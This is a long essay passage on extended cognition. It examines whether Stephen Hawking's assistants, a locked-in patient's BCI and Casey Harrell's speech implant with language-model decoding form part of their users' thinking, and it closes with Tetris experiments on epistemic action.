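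Later, more of the work passed between people, which made it more visible. Students and colleagues would write a formula on a blackboard, and Hawking would look at it, say whether he agreed, and perhaps say what should come next. Hartle, who wrote papers with him over four decades, describes a similar process in *The Genesis of the No-Boundary Wave Function of the Universe* (2022), but gives Hawking a more active part. The collaborators discussed their ideas and wrote any equations they needed on the board. When Hawking wanted to correct an equation or propose a new one, he described it in words, and Hartle or their colleague Thomas Hertog wrote it down. Hartle says this was perhaps a little slower than usual, but that they made fewer mistakes.

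In most respects, Hartle found working with Hawking quite ordinary. In *Working With Stephen*, a speech for Hawking's 75th birthday conference, Hartle (2017) says that all the collaborators supplied ideas, examined one another's and settled disagreements by argument. His example dates from about 1971, when Hawking could still speak and write. Hawking had guessed that several electrically charged black holes could stay in balance, with their electrical repulsion cancelling their gravitational attraction. Hartle happened to know where to find the mathematical description of such a spacetime, and this began their first paper together.

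Their best-known joint work, a 1983 proposal about the quantum state of the universe, also drew on an idea from each man. Hartle had been using path integrals, which add up contributions from all possible histories of a system, to define quantum states in cosmology. Hawking had suggested in 1981 that the universe began as a smooth geometry with four dimensions of space and none of time. They combined these ideas in Santa Barbara in the summer of 1982, when few people could understand Hawking's speech and he could not write.

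Hartle's recollections have some limits as evidence. The 2017 text was an after-dinner speech in Hawking's honour, and in 2022 he was recalling events from almost forty years earlier. He also admits that for years he played down his own part to avoid weakening Hawking's chances of a Nobel Prize. But he is specific about who brought which idea, and he had no obvious reason in 2022 to invent the blackboard routine, which agrees with what other colleagues report.

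### Papers written alone and with others

A fall in the share of papers Hawking published alone would not show that his disease had made him depend more on other people for his physics. Dean and Gordon note that travel and new forms of communication made scientific collaboration easier during his career, so he might have written more joint papers even if he had been healthy. He also grew older and better known, and a senior professor usually has more students and visitors to write with than a young researcher.

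Yearly figures would be more informative than a total. If losing the ability to write or speak had quickly stopped him from producing papers of his own, the figures should change soon after 1975 or 1985. Comparing him with other theorists of the same age in the same field would also help.

Even yearly figures would show only whose names were on the papers. When Hartle returned to Cambridge to continue their work on the quantum state of the universe, he found that Hawking had already completed a simplified model. Hawking wanted to publish it jointly, but Hartle refused because he had not done a significant part of the calculations, so the paper appeared under Hawking's name alone. Hawking could not have written the paper by hand, and Hartle doesn't say who wrote down the equations. In a count of authors, the paper would appear as Hawking's own work, although it grew out of a collaboration.

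## What Hawking's case shows about the boundary of a mind

The names on Hawking's papers make him look more solitary than he was. Mialet argues in *Hawking Incorporated* (2012) that he looked solitary because so many people and machines worked around him. She calls him a "distributed-centered subject", meaning that his intellectual abilities, identity and even body extended over more people and things than anyone else's, which made him "the most singular of all".

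### The thesis

Mialet gives the example of a president photographed at the window of the Oval Office, who seems to face the world alone because the advisers have just left the room. Powerful people need staff and equipment, and the more they have, the more they seem to stand alone. Mialet had developed this idea before she studied Hawking, in research begun in 1992 on François Montel, a scientist at the French oil company Elf Aquitaine. Montel wrote programs that simulated petroleum fluids, passed on his know-how to colleagues and placed doctoral students in well-known laboratories. These links brought him problems and information from several fields, which helped him invent more and so look more like a lone inventor.

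This claim is partly about Hawking's reputation and partly about Hawking himself. His staff could have made him look like a solitary genius without being part of his mind. Mialet's evidence about his reputation is strong, but it doesn't show who did the thinking. As *In search of the real Stephen Hawking* (Harris, 2013) describes it, his assistants kept an archive of his earlier comments for reuse, and journalists treated the repeated anecdotes as revelations. When he said something unexpected, such as that he opposed the Iraq war, journalists often ignored it.

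Mialet is bolder in an article for Wired, *On Stephen Hawking, Vader and Being More Machine Than Human* (2013), where she calls Hawking's genius "profoundly located, material, and collective in nature". In a passage quoted in io9's *Is Stephen Hawking ‘more machine now than man’?*, his human and machine assistants "complete his thoughts through their work", whereas assistants usually carry out what the person in charge has already thought of. Hawking's assistants classify, translate and perform, and they give meaning to what he produces.

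It is not clear what completing a thought involves. Suppose Hawking selects two words and an assistant turns them into an instruction about computer files. If he already had the whole instruction in mind, the assistant has completed his sentence, and could have got it wrong. If he had not decided what should happen to the files, the assistant has decided for him and he has let the decision stand. Only in the second case has someone else finished his thought, and what they added came from their own mind. One of Mialet's examples is Hawking answering "yes" when asked whether he wants to attend a conference, after which he can cross the world having only twitched an eyebrow. Once he had decided to go, other people worked out how to get him there. Unless he had begun to think about flights, they had no thought of his to complete.

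Mialet also maintains that Hawking was no exception. In the Berggruen Institute's *Hélène Mialet Remembers Stephen Hawking*, she says there was "nothing specific" about him as a scientist, since senior scientists mostly have students who do the calculations, and that his disability only made this visible. This is plausible for calculations, but less so for much of what she observed. When Hawking wanted an equation on the blackboard, somebody had to write it for him, whereas most physicists would write it themselves. Mialet says she could see such operations because other people performed what one able-bodied person normally does alone. If so, Hawking's case shows that several people can share this work, even though most physicists do it alone.

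### Reviewers and angry readers

Most reviewers accepted that an unusual case can reveal something about ordinary science. The historian Ken Alder (2015), in *Science, INC*, compares the book to microhistory, which examines exceptional people or events to find general patterns. He adds that the average scientific paper now has more than five authors, twice as many as in the 1980s. Turney (2012), in *Hawking Incorporated*, calls Hawking's way of working "abnormally normal", because he delegated out of necessity what other researchers delegate to get their work done. Both describe scientific work well, but a paper with five authors could be the product of five ordinary minds, so the growth of collaboration is not evidence that minds extend.

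The publisher's page for *Hawking Incorporated* (University of Chicago Press, 2012) reprints favourable extracts from reviews. The historian Jon Agar finds in the case "exaggerated but important features of ordinary science". *Hélène Mialet, Hawking Incorporated* (Barany, 2013), a review by another historian, values the questions the book raises about how individual and collective scientific work are related. The disability scholar Tanya Titchkosky is more interested in how Hawking came to be able to do things at all. She thinks the book shows how a network of power and knowledge, which she calls ableist, makes various abilities possible. If she is right, a disabled person with a less impressive network may seem less capable for reasons that have little to do with their mind.

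Harris is more reserved. She says Mialet interviewed a dozen or so people, although Mialet writes of hundreds whom she researched, observed or interviewed. The students, who are the most important witnesses on the physics, insisted that Hawking helped them but often struggled to explain how. This isn't strong evidence that he contributed little, since many people would find it hard to explain what a good supervisor does.

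The public reaction was much worse. The Wired article appeared on Hawking's birthday in January 2013, and after the Daily Mail picked it up, Mialet received emails whose violence and cruelty astonished her. A press report reposted as *A top scientist who branded Professor* (2013) attributes to her the claim that Hawking did not need his body because his field was theoretical. She had described that popular view in order to reject it. The report also quotes Farah Nazeer of the Motor Neurone Disease Association, a British charity, who responded with Hawking's remark that people with the disease are normal people with an abnormal condition.

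Nazeer's objection has some force even against what Mialet actually wrote. She called Hawking "a brain in a vat" and said that his identity had become the property of a network of people and machines. Few people would write this about a healthy professor with a secretary and several students. Mialet can reply that something similar is true of everyone, but her article was about one disabled man, and its title compared him to Darth Vader.

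### Thinking and communicating

Mialet writes that "a complex nexus of humans and machines allowed Hawking to think". If this means that he could not have thought without them, Mialet is confusing thinking with communicating. Bauby, who dictated his book by blinking, composed and memorised his paragraphs before the person taking his dictation arrived.

Bauby's case is a good counterexample to the claim that a person who needs help to communicate needs the same help to think. It is less helpful for judging how much of his physics Hawking could have done alone. Bauby had written for a living before his stroke, and he had to remember only a few paragraphs of prose. Some of the calculations behind Hawking's papers took students months. Healthy physicists don't try to do such calculations by memorising a page at a time, and nobody could do much of the work that way.

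In *Stephen Hawking, Hawking Incorporated, and the Myth of the Lone Genius*, published in Scientific American in December 2014, Mialet grants that the mind is essential and that Hawking's worked well, but asks whether a mind is all one needs to produce scientific theories. She describes an evening at his house when she asked him how he thought. He answered "Pictures," and a nurse came in to end the visit before she could ask more.

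Later in her article, Mialet says that physicists need instruments, students, diagrams and money "if they are to think". Producing a theory includes checking it, arguing about it and publishing it, and much of this is not thinking by the person who had the idea. By using "think" for the whole process, she turns a reasonable claim about science into a surprising one about minds. Bauby's case counts only against the claim about minds.

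### Thought in completely locked-in people

Completely locked-in people cannot move at all, unlike Bauby and Hawking, so they are a harder test of whether thinking can continue without communication. Niels Birbaumer and his colleagues once proposed that it cannot continue for long. Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues explain the reasoning in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (2024). People learn to connect a situation with a response and the response with its effect. Someone who is completely paralysed can no longer produce any effect they want, so these connections should weaken, much as a rat stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food. Eventually the person would stop forming plans and goals. Silvoni and colleagues say that a single patient could disprove the proposal by learning to communicate through a BCI after becoming completely locked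 in.

Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022), in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, describe a man with ALS who seems to have done so. He last managed to communicate with eye movements in February 2019, and in March surgeons placed two grids of 64 electrodes in his motor cortex. For almost three months the researchers asked him to imagine or attempt movements, and they found no signal they could use. On day 86 they tried letting him hear his own brain activity. The system measured how fast selected neurons fired, scaled the rate to a number r between 0 and 1, and played a tone with a frequency, in hertz, of

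f = 120 + 360r

The man learned to raise the tone for "yes" and lower it for "no". A synthetic voice then read out groups of letters, followed by single letters, and he accepted or rejected each one. In practice rounds before spelling, he matched the target tone in 4,936 of 5,700 trials, compared with about 2,850 expected from guessing.

On the second day of free spelling he thanked Birbaumer and his team. In later sessions he asked to be given a beer through his feeding tube, said he wanted to watch a film with his four-year-old son, and told his carers how to position his head. He wrote in English to some of the researchers because they were not native German speakers, and he suggested improvements to the software. He could hardly have done this without goals, memories and some idea of what his readers knew.

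He spelled about one character a minute, whereas Hawking at his slowest managed about one word. Chaudhary and colleagues report that he produced intelligible text on 44 of the 107 days when he tried to spell, with three of them judging what was intelligible. They also acknowledge that more sensitive measurements might have detected some remaining muscle control, in which case he was not completely locked in.

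Another reason for caution is the group's record. In 2017 Chaudhary, Birbaumer and others reported in PLOS Biology that four completely locked-in people had answered yes-or-no questions through a cap that measured blood flow in the brain. The journal retracted the paper in 2019, after an investigation by the German Research Foundation faulted how the group had handled its data. Birbaumer (2024) still counts those four patients as evidence against the loss of thought in *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!*. Without them, the case depends heavily on one man, and another laboratory should repeat the result. His sentences are better evidence than yes-or-no answers, though, because chance is much less likely to produce a specific request, such as his for goulash soup.

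Birbaumer now writes that the extinction of thinking "does not take place", but in the same article he assumes that thinking partly fades over several years without communication. The man's case can't exclude this, because he had been unable to communicate for only about four months before the tones worked, and he already knew the spelling system. Silvoni and colleagues therefore want to revise the hypothesis to include social conditions as well as the length of paralysis. But failures with other patients may have a simpler cause. *Optical brain imaging and its application to neurofeedback* points to evidence that sleep becomes fragmented in this state, so researchers need to check whether patients are alert during tests. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, note that complete paralysis of the eyes can prevent doctors from telling whether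 a patient is even conscious.

The failed attempts before day 86 bear on the argument about Hawking because they show why thinking should not be confused with communicating. Birbaumer recalls growing hopeless and asking himself whether the man could have stopped thinking after only a few months. In fact, the researchers had been using a method that did not work for him, and it would have been a serious mistake to infer from his silence that he had no thoughts.

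If thinking did fade after many years of complete paralysis, that would show that people need to act and see results to keep thinking, not that a communication device is part of anyone's mind. A defender of embedded cognition could readily accept that need. The man's case counts against the strong claim that people can't think without a way to express themselves, at least over a few months, but it doesn't show that someone in his condition could do cosmology.

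### The helpers compared

The questions from the earlier discussion of tests have different answers for different helpers, except the question about a direct connection to the brain. None of the helpers had one, because Hawking dealt with them all through his senses and whatever muscles he could still use.

| Question | Synthesizer | Word predictor | Graduate assistant | Student who calculates | Co-author |
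|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What does it contribute? | Sound | Possible words | Interpretation and practical decisions | Calculations and ways of doing them | Ideas and objections |
| 2. Is it available and adapted to him? | Yes | Yes | Mostly | For a few years | From time to time |
| 3. Could he catch its mistakes? | Yes, by ear | Yes, on the screen | Some of them | Some of them | Often, and the reverse |
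| 4. Does it help with many tasks? | Anything spoken | Anything written | Travel, talks and equipment | Physics | Particular problems |
| 5. Do they keep affecting each other? | Very little | At every word | When they talk | At meetings, often far apart | Throughout a discussion |
| 6. Would changing it change his thinking? | Hardly | Perhaps his wording | Rarely his physics | Yes, through the results | Yes |

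The synthesizer is the clearest case of a tool. In the passage quoted by io9, Mialet calls the voice "another instrument of thought" because a man who can't speak has to be clearer in his own mind about what he wants to say. But the pressure to be brief and clear came mainly from how slowly Hawking selected words. If he could have typed quickly, he could have rambled with the same synthesizer. He identified with its voice, which may have made it part of how he saw himself without making it part of his thinking.

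The word predictor could influence Hawking's wording, but he saw each suggestion and could refuse it. According to Alder, people around Hawking programmed his computer in advance to streamline his choice of words, so some of what looked like the machine's contribution came from them. The text already on the screen is a better candidate than the predictor for being part of his thinking, because he could reread a half-written argument and see what should come next, as other people do with a draft on paper.

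The archive of Hawking's earlier comments is the closest thing in his office to Otto's notebook. He had presumably endorsed what was in it, and he could call up an answer when he needed one. But somebody else maintained it, and he may have remembered the stories and used the archive only to avoid retyping them. Mialet also says his utterances were written in advance "either by Hawking or someone in his embodied network". An answer someone else drafted would hardly count as his memory unless he had approved it.

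The graduate assistant begins to understand what Hawking is trying to do. According to Alder, the people around Hawking anticipated his wishes, guessed at his ideas and even made jokes on his behalf. If an assistant thinks of a joke that Hawking would have enjoyed, it is still the assistant's joke, even if Hawking adopts it afterwards, as a politician can adopt a speechwriter's line. Most of the assistant's decisions were about travel and equipment, so they affected whether Hawking could give a lecture more than they affected what he believed about black holes.

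Students contributed far more to the physics. Mialet writes in Scientific American that Hawking sometimes sent a student away with only an idea and a model. The student worked for months, then came back to demonstrate the result, which Hawking accepted or rejected with a blink. A rejection could mean several more months of work. Harris adds that students learned to phrase their questions so that he could tell them as much as possible with the least effort.

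A series of n yes-or-no answers can choose among 2ⁿ options, so three blinks are enough to pick one of eight approaches to a problem, but the student has to think of the eight. Hawking's "no" might depend on a long chain of visual reasoning that the student never saw, so a short answer doesn't mean he did little thinking. Still, the details of the calculation came from the student. In the months between meetings, the student worked on paper, where each line they wrote shaped the next, while Hawking was busy with something else. If the calculation was part of his thinking, then part of his thinking went on without his knowing the next step.

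Hawking's exchange with a co-author such as Hartle was much closer. At the blackboard, each man's suggestion changed what the other thought next, which is the continuous interaction that Palermos requires. By that test, each was equally part of the other's thinking, as would be true of any two physicists who argue well together. It seems more natural to say that two people were thinking about one problem, and that neither would have reached the same answer alone.

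A helper with a mind of their own is the hardest case because their most useful contributions already belong to them. If a machine had done the student's calculation, one could argue that the calculation was part of Hawking's thinking, since nobody else was doing it. But the student understands the steps, may believe the result before Hawking hears of it, and can think Hawking is wrong to reject it. One piece of thinking can belong to two people without contradiction. Clark and Chalmers allowed for something like this in their secretary example, but a student who works things out independently is a harder case than a secretary who keeps a list of appointments.

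Counting students' calculations as Hawking's thinking would also raise a question of fairness, because it would be harder to say what credit he owed them. In Alder's account, Hawking delegates problems to students and then "signs" his name to their work (the quotation marks are Alder's). Mialet recognises that her view has such consequences, and lists authorship, salaries and rewards among the things people might have to reconsider.

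### Extended, embedded or distributed

The strongest support for the extended reading in Hawking's physics comes from his use of diagrams. In her Scientific American article, Mialet calls the Penrose diagrams that students drew for him a kind of intellectual prosthesis. If he looked at one to find out whether a signal could escape from a black hole, inspecting it was a step in working out the answer, much like turning a shape on the screen in Tetris. But Alder says Hawking thought geometrically with and without diagrams, so he didn't always need one in front of him. A defender of embedded cognition can say that the diagrams made his reasoning easier but that all of it happened in his head. The embedded view can also explain why he preferred problems he could picture once he was unable to write equations.

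Mialet's fieldwork supports the distributed reading best. In the Berggruen Institute interview, she says that she shows "a system that produces intelligence". If she means a system that produced papers, lectures and answers to journalists, she documents it well, and her claim can be true even if Hawking's own mind was no larger than anyone else's.

A single case can't settle the choice between the extended and embedded readings, because both predict that Hawking would have done less physics without his students and diagrams. Nobody can compare him with an equally talented Hawking who had no helpers, or with a healthy one. The effects of his disability are also difficult to separate from those of his fame. He had assistants partly because he could not move and partly because thousands of people wanted something from him, and the second reason also applies to many healthy celebrities.

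The timing of the fieldwork is another limitation. Mialet told the Berggruen Institute that the project began in 1996 and she finished the book in 2010. By 1996, Hawking's discovery of black hole radiation was more than twenty years old, and his proposal with Hartle about the quantum state of the universe had been published thirteen years earlier. He did that work before he had a speech synthesizer, with help from family, students and colleagues, so the network Mialet observed was not the one that helped him produce his best-known physics.

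## Two years of home use of a speech implant

Casey Harrell, a climate campaigner with ALS, provides more direct evidence about implants than Hawking, who never communicated through one. Harrell joined a trial of implanted BCIs in 2023, when he was 45 and had had symptoms for about five years. He could still move his eyes, and his neck and face a little, but strangers could not understand his speech. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that without an implant he communicated 6.8 correct words a minute through someone practised at interpreting his speech, and 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. English conversation usually runs at about 160 words a minute.

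In July 2023 surgeons at the University of California, Davis, inserted four grids of 64 electrodes each into the part of a man's left motor cortex that controls the muscles of speech. He first used the system 25 days later, with a vocabulary of 50 words, and cried when the words he was trying to say appeared on the screen. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the next two years, in which the research device became his usual way of talking, writing and using a computer at home.

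### From an attempt to speak to a spoken sentence

The procedure for one sentence is roughly as follows:

1. Harrell tries to say the sentence. At first he made sounds, but he later switched to mouthing the words silently because it tired him less. The electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons as he does this.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns the recent activity into probabilities for the 39 phonemes of American English, which are the sounds that make up words, and for silence.
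3. A language model based on how often short runs of words occur in English finds likely words that fit these probabilities, from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The words appear on the screen while he is still speaking.
4. When he finishes, the system reprocesses the whole sentence and lists the 100 most likely versions. A large language model then scores these again, and the best one goes on the screen. With the newest decoder this typically takes a little under two seconds.
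5. Harrell can pick another version of the sentence, replace single words from a list of suggestions, or spell a word out. He then rates the sentence as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect.
6. He can play the sentence aloud in a synthetic copy of the voice he had before his illness, or send it to his computer as if he had typed it.

Harrell usually does the rating and correcting by looking at large buttons on the screen while an eye tracker follows his gaze. This part of the system is not strictly a BCI, since it relies on his eye muscles. He can also move a cursor by trying to move his right hand, and the system decodes the attempted movement from the same electrodes. He mostly uses the cursor for his personal computer. In the published peer-review file for the 2026 paper, the researchers predict that he could control everything with this cursor if he lost reliable control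 of his gaze.

### What the numbers measure

By day 678 after the operation, the system had run for 3,801 hours of personal use, and Harrell had communicated 183,060 sentences, or 1,960,163 words. He averaged 56 words a minute, eight or nine times his earlier speed. At that rate, all those words would take only about 580 hours to say, so for most of the 3,801 hours the system was on and ready but he wasn't speaking.

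Card and colleagues write in their summary that no researchers were present during these hours, but the total includes sessions before day 281, and in that period a member of the research team had to connect the equipment. After that, his care partners were allowed to connect it. He used the system on 364 of the next 397 days, for an average of 9.5 hours a day compared with 3.7 before, so most of the use was independent of the researchers.

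The system got 53.3% of the 183,060 sentences completely right without correction. Harrell corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% as mostly correct, which leaves just under 8% incorrect. He counted even "cat" for "cats" as a mistake. In the sentences he corrected, he changed 31,557 of 248,586 words, or a little over one word per sentence.

"Mostly correct" is a much looser category. In the supplement to the 2026 paper, Harrell says he uses it when at least two-thirds of the words are right. One sentence he rated this way was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A listener would know that this was odd but not which words were wrong. Language models tend to turn errors into fluent English, which makes the text easier to read but some of the errors harder for anyone but Harrell to notice.

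The paper also reports an accuracy above 99%, which measures something else. Researchers showed Harrell sentences on a screen, he tried to say them, and the researchers compared the output with the prompt:

word error rate = (substituted + missing + added words) / (words in the prompt)

They could do this because they knew the right answer. The 99% figure also applies to sentences he tried to say aloud, at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the prompts silently, as he came to do in everyday use, accuracy was 96.5% at about 50 words a minute.

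Counting whole sentences also gives a lower figure than counting words. If a system gets each word right with probability p, and errors are independent, the probability of getting all n words in a sentence right is pⁿ. Harrell's sentences averaged about 11 words, so the system would get about 90% of them right with p = 0.99 and about 68% with p = 0.965. The observed 53.3% is lower than both, so the counting method doesn't fully explain the difference. This calculation is rough, since sentences vary in length and errors tend to cluster, but Card and colleagues acknowledge that free conversation was not consistently as accurate as prompted speech. They found that accuracy varied with Harrell's tiredness, his speed and the topic. Many of the sentences also date from before the best decoder was ready.

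The home figures also depend on Harrell's own ratings, because only he knew what he had tried to say. He told the researchers that he pressed the wrong rating button less than 1% of the time, but they could not check this independently. They had tried a more demanding check on an early set of 1,189 sentences, which involved questioning him and would hardly be practical for 183,060. According to a preprint of the 2024 paper by Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, they established what he had meant in 925 of the early sentences, partly by asking him, and found that 3.7% of the words were wrong.

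These results come from one man, and other people may do better or worse. In Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use*, Edward Chang, a neurosurgeon who works on a rival system, warns that how well the device works may depend heavily on Harrell's remaining ability to move his mouth and make sounds. If so, the results might not carry over to someone who is completely locked in.

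### Who chose the word?

The decoder tended to confuse phonemes that the mouth forms in similar ways. The lips form both "p" and "b", for example, so the brain activity for "pills" and "bills" may be hard to tell apart. In an invented example, Harrell has said "could you bring me my", and the activity for the next word fits "bills" slightly better than "pills", but the language model assigns "pills" three times the probability of "bills" after those words.

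| | "bills" | "pills" |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the brain activity | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Language model's expectation | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Product of the two | 0.0055 | 0.0135 |

"Pills" wins by about five to two and appears on the screen, although the brain evidence alone favoured "bills".

A real system compares whole sentences, and its engineers decide how much weight each kind of evidence gets. Tanimura, in a student report at Stanford, gives the formula from an earlier speech implant, which adds weighted scores for the brain signal and for two language models. With a single language model, a simplified version would be

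score = log(fit with brain activity) + λ × log(expectation)

If λ is 1, this gives the same ranking as multiplying. If λ is below about 0.18, "bills" ranks first. So the word on the screen also depends on λ, which engineers set before the conversation began.

The language model makes a large difference to accuracy. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) reports that that earlier implant, used by a woman with ALS, got 19.7% of phonemes and 23.8% of words wrong. When the researchers reprocessed her recordings with a better language model, word errors fell to 17.4%. Phoneme errors did not change, so the whole improvement came from better predictions of English word sequences.

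If Harrell was trying to say "pills", he chose the word and the language model helped recover it from a noisy signal. If he was trying to say "bills", the system replaced his word with another. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. They differ in what he tried to say, which he had settled before the decoder produced anything. So it is reasonable to say that the brain signal and the language model jointly determined the word on the screen, but not the word he meant. A chatbot that drafts a whole reply is different, because there may be no earlier attempt to compare the draft with.

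People make the same kind of guess when they listen. A nurse may hear a patient's mumbled "bills" as "pills" because she expects that word. Her expectation helps her understand the patient, but nobody would call it part of the patient's thinking. The language model guesses in much the same way, except that Harrell can see its guess before the sentence goes any further.

At first, the language models received no information about the conversation except the brain signal. From day 361, engineers also supplied Harrell's recently decoded sentences as context. Suppose he had just said that the electricity company had written again. The language model might now give "bills" a probability of 0.04 and "pills" 0.005, and the system would favor "bills" by almost ten to one. This context should usually bring the output closer to what he meant, but an earlier sentence that the system had decoded wrongly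 could also lead to new errors.

Harrell has noticed that context matters, and says in the supplement that the decoder does worst on sentences of about three words or fewer. He also suspects that most of the completely wrong sentences come from "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word". Presumably he repeats a single word until the system gets it, which gives the language model almost no context. Nobody has counted the errors that arose this way, but if he is right, his insistence on the exact word accounts for part of the error rate.

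His persistence takes time. Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues (2026) report in *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* that he spent an average of 62 seconds on each visit to the latest version of the correction screen, and that 59% of the sentences were fully correct afterwards. With two earlier versions he spent 19 and 34 seconds, but only about 40% were fully correct. In 62 seconds he could have said nearly 60 more words, so in conversation he often leaves a sentence that is good enough, though a report for work may be worth the extra time.

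The correction screen, where another language model suggests replacements, is also where the software is most likely to influence his choice of words. If he wanted "glad" but the list offered "happy", he might choose "happy" to save time. The ratings don't measure how often this happens, because he might reasonably mark a sentence as correct after choosing the word himself.

At the other extreme, when Harrell fell asleep with the system running, it occasionally detected speech that wasn't there and decoded nonsense. The researchers identified 3,714 "sentences" from times when he was probably asleep or very tired, compared with 139,364 from times when he was alert. They inferred this from the eye tracker, which had found no gaze for at least two minutes, so some of the 3,714 may have been real attempts to speak. The sentences decoded while he slept came from his brain activity and the usual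 language models, but he didn't say them, because he wasn't trying to speak.

### What still depends on other people

Every morning someone has to connect Harrell to the machine, which takes about 20 minutes. *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, by Harrell and Card, describes how his wife starts the computers, cleans the skin around the two metal connectors on his head and plugs in the cables. He then spends about five minutes on calibration exercises before he can talk. In surveys by Peracha and colleagues, he rated his independence at 4 or 5 out of 5 once the system was running, but said he relied completely on a care partner to set it up. The researchers did not formally collect care partners' views, so there is no comparable record of his wife's experience over the two years.

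The cables lead to four networked computers on a wheeled cart. One controls the recording, another processes the signals, a third runs the decoder and the display, and the fourth runs the language models. He can use the system in different rooms and has used it on his balcony, but he can't take it away from home.

Engineers also worked on the system throughout the study. The supplement lists 29 updates between days 147 and 654. On day 412 they fixed a serious bug in the software that keeps the speech decoder calibrated, and accuracy improved immediately. Around day 600 they replaced the decoder with a different kind of neural network. Harrell came up with some of the changes, including the "one word wrong" rating and sound effects, such as a sad trombone, that play when he says certain words. The study therefore shows that he could use the system each day without a researcher, but not that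 it would have worked as well for two years without a research team maintaining it.

He still relies on other people, but the implant has changed what he needs from them. When he enrolled, he depended on others to dress, eat and move his wheelchair. An assistant used to interpret his speech, though he says even the assistant was losing the ability to understand him. He now uses the device to give an assistant instructions and feedback. Card and colleagues report that he kept a full-time job during the study, while Harrell wrote in June 2026 that he was consulting part time.

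### Is the implant part of his thinking?

The questions used earlier for Hawking's helpers have fairly clear answers here:

1. What does it contribute? The decoder works out which words Harrell is trying to say, and the language models settle doubtful cases. They don't supply the point he wants to make. Apart from a list of his last five sentences, the system doesn't store anything for him to look up.
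2. Is it available and adapted to him? At home, it can run for up to 19 hours once someone has set it up. The speech decoder keeps learning from sentences he has marked as correct. He has adapted too, and no longer thinks about moving his hand when he moves the cursor.
3. Could he catch its mistakes? Yes, and he usually looks for them. He switches the ratings off a few times a week, for instance when he needs to talk quickly in an emergency, but estimates that this affects less than 1% of his sentences.
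4. Does it help with many tasks? He uses it for conversation, work, shopping and managing his money, and for reading to his seven-year-old daughter.
5. Do they keep affecting each other? Only a little while he is speaking. Words reach the screen about a fifth of a second late, and Card and colleagues doubt that he steers his speech from moment to moment by watching them. They saw no temporary drop in accuracy when they switched decoders, which fits this view, though they did not test it formally. The two affect each other much more when he is correcting a sentence or moving the cursor.
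6. Would changing it change his thinking? A different decoder puts different words on the screen, but there is no evidence that it changes what he means to say. Nobody has tested this directly.
7. Does it connect directly to the brain? Only on the way out, like other speech implants.

The implant does very well on Rupert's test for mechanisms that contribute to many different tasks, but so would a healthy person's mouth, which takes part in nearly all the same activities. This suggests that the implant mainly replaces the nerves and muscles between the user's motor cortex and a listener, and does some of the listener's guesswork. His brain still finds the words and plans how to say them, and the decoder works from those plans. He also kept the highest possible score on a short test of mental function for the first eight months after surgery. Such a test would miss subtle changes, but his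 scores give no reason to think that the implant was making up for a loss of thinking.

A defender of extended cognition could point instead to the sentences on the screen, which Harrell can reread and revise as Hawking could. The implant matters here because it lets him write a draft quickly enough to use it in his thinking, but a keyboard would matter for the same reason.

An embedded theorist can accept that the implant has changed what Harrell thinks about. Harrell writes that others used to translate a tiny fraction of what he wanted to express, in an almost silent room, and that he could not keep up with a conversation. Now he can help his daughter with a problem at school while she is still talking about it. People answer him, and he has to think about their answers. The effect on his mind is large, but it comes from the people he talks to as much as from the device.

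### Harrell's system and Hawking's

The most obvious difference is speed. At 56 words a minute, a 5,000-word lecture would take Harrell about an hour and a half, not counting corrections, whereas Hawking at his slowest would have needed more than 80 hours. Harrell's listeners have much less reason to guess the end of a sentence than Hawking's assistants, who could wait several minutes for it. In NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026), Harrell says that the system lets him communicate more naturally than any other technology he has tried. Both men relied on software that predicts words, but Hawking's suggested words he had not finished spelling, while Harrell's mostly interprets words he has already tried to say.

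Hawking and Harrell could both reject what the software offered, but at different points. Hawking had to select each word before it entered his text, which took time. Harrell's words appear on a screen while he is still speaking, so anyone in the room can read them before he has approved them. If he does nothing, the system's version stays on the screen, but he can still stop a bad sentence before the synthetic voice says it. He would like a future device to turn his brain activity into a voice without text in between. That would sound more natural, but he could not check a sentence before others heard it.

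They also depended on other people in different ways. Hawking needed someone to maintain his equipment and often to interpret a short message, but his computer was on his wheelchair and he lectured around the world with it. Harrell needs less help with interpretation but more from engineers. He has had brain surgery, cables connect his head to a cart of computers, and he writes that he does not usually leave his house. Making the system portable is first on his list of the improvements he most wants.

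## Laboratory experiments on agency, ownership and adaptation

Harrell's two years at home show what a person can do with an implant, but nobody deliberately made the system say the opposite of what he meant. Experimenters have done similar things in the laboratory, closing a paralysed man's hand when he was trying to open it and letting people "control" a virtual hand through a cap that was not connected to anything. Because they change one thing at a time, it is easier to tell which claim about a device their results support.

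### Turning pieces in order to think

Clark and Chalmers relied on the observation that Tetris players turn pieces on the screen to find out whether they fit. The players could instead have already decided where a piece should go and been correcting mistakes. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, tested this by recording the timing of every keystroke. Pieces arrive in random orientations, so if players always decided first, a piece with four orientations would need 0, 1, 2 or 3 turns equally often, an average of 1.5. Players turned the pieces more than that. They occasionally began within a tenth of a second of a piece appearing, when it was still partly off the screen and they might not have known its shape.

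These very early turns are the best evidence that players act to get information. Turning a piece as it emerges reveals its hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players were more likely to do this when the visible part could belong to two different pieces that start in the same column. When the starting column was enough to tell them which piece it was, they turned it no more often than a piece whose visible part was unambiguous. Yet none of the players interviewed had noticed that pieces start in different columns.

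The evidence that turning a piece on the screen saves time is weaker. The estimate that turning a piece mentally takes about a second comes from a pilot test in which three players judged whether two shapes were the same or mirror images. Their response times included looking at both shapes and pressing a key. For L-shaped pieces, average times were between about 0.6 and 1.3 seconds, whether the shapes differed by 0 or 180 degrees. An extra 90 degrees of mental rotation therefore added at most about 0.35 seconds, hardly more than the 0.3 seconds it takes to choose and press the rotate button. Pressing the button may still spare the player's attention and memory, as Kirsh and Maglio also argue.

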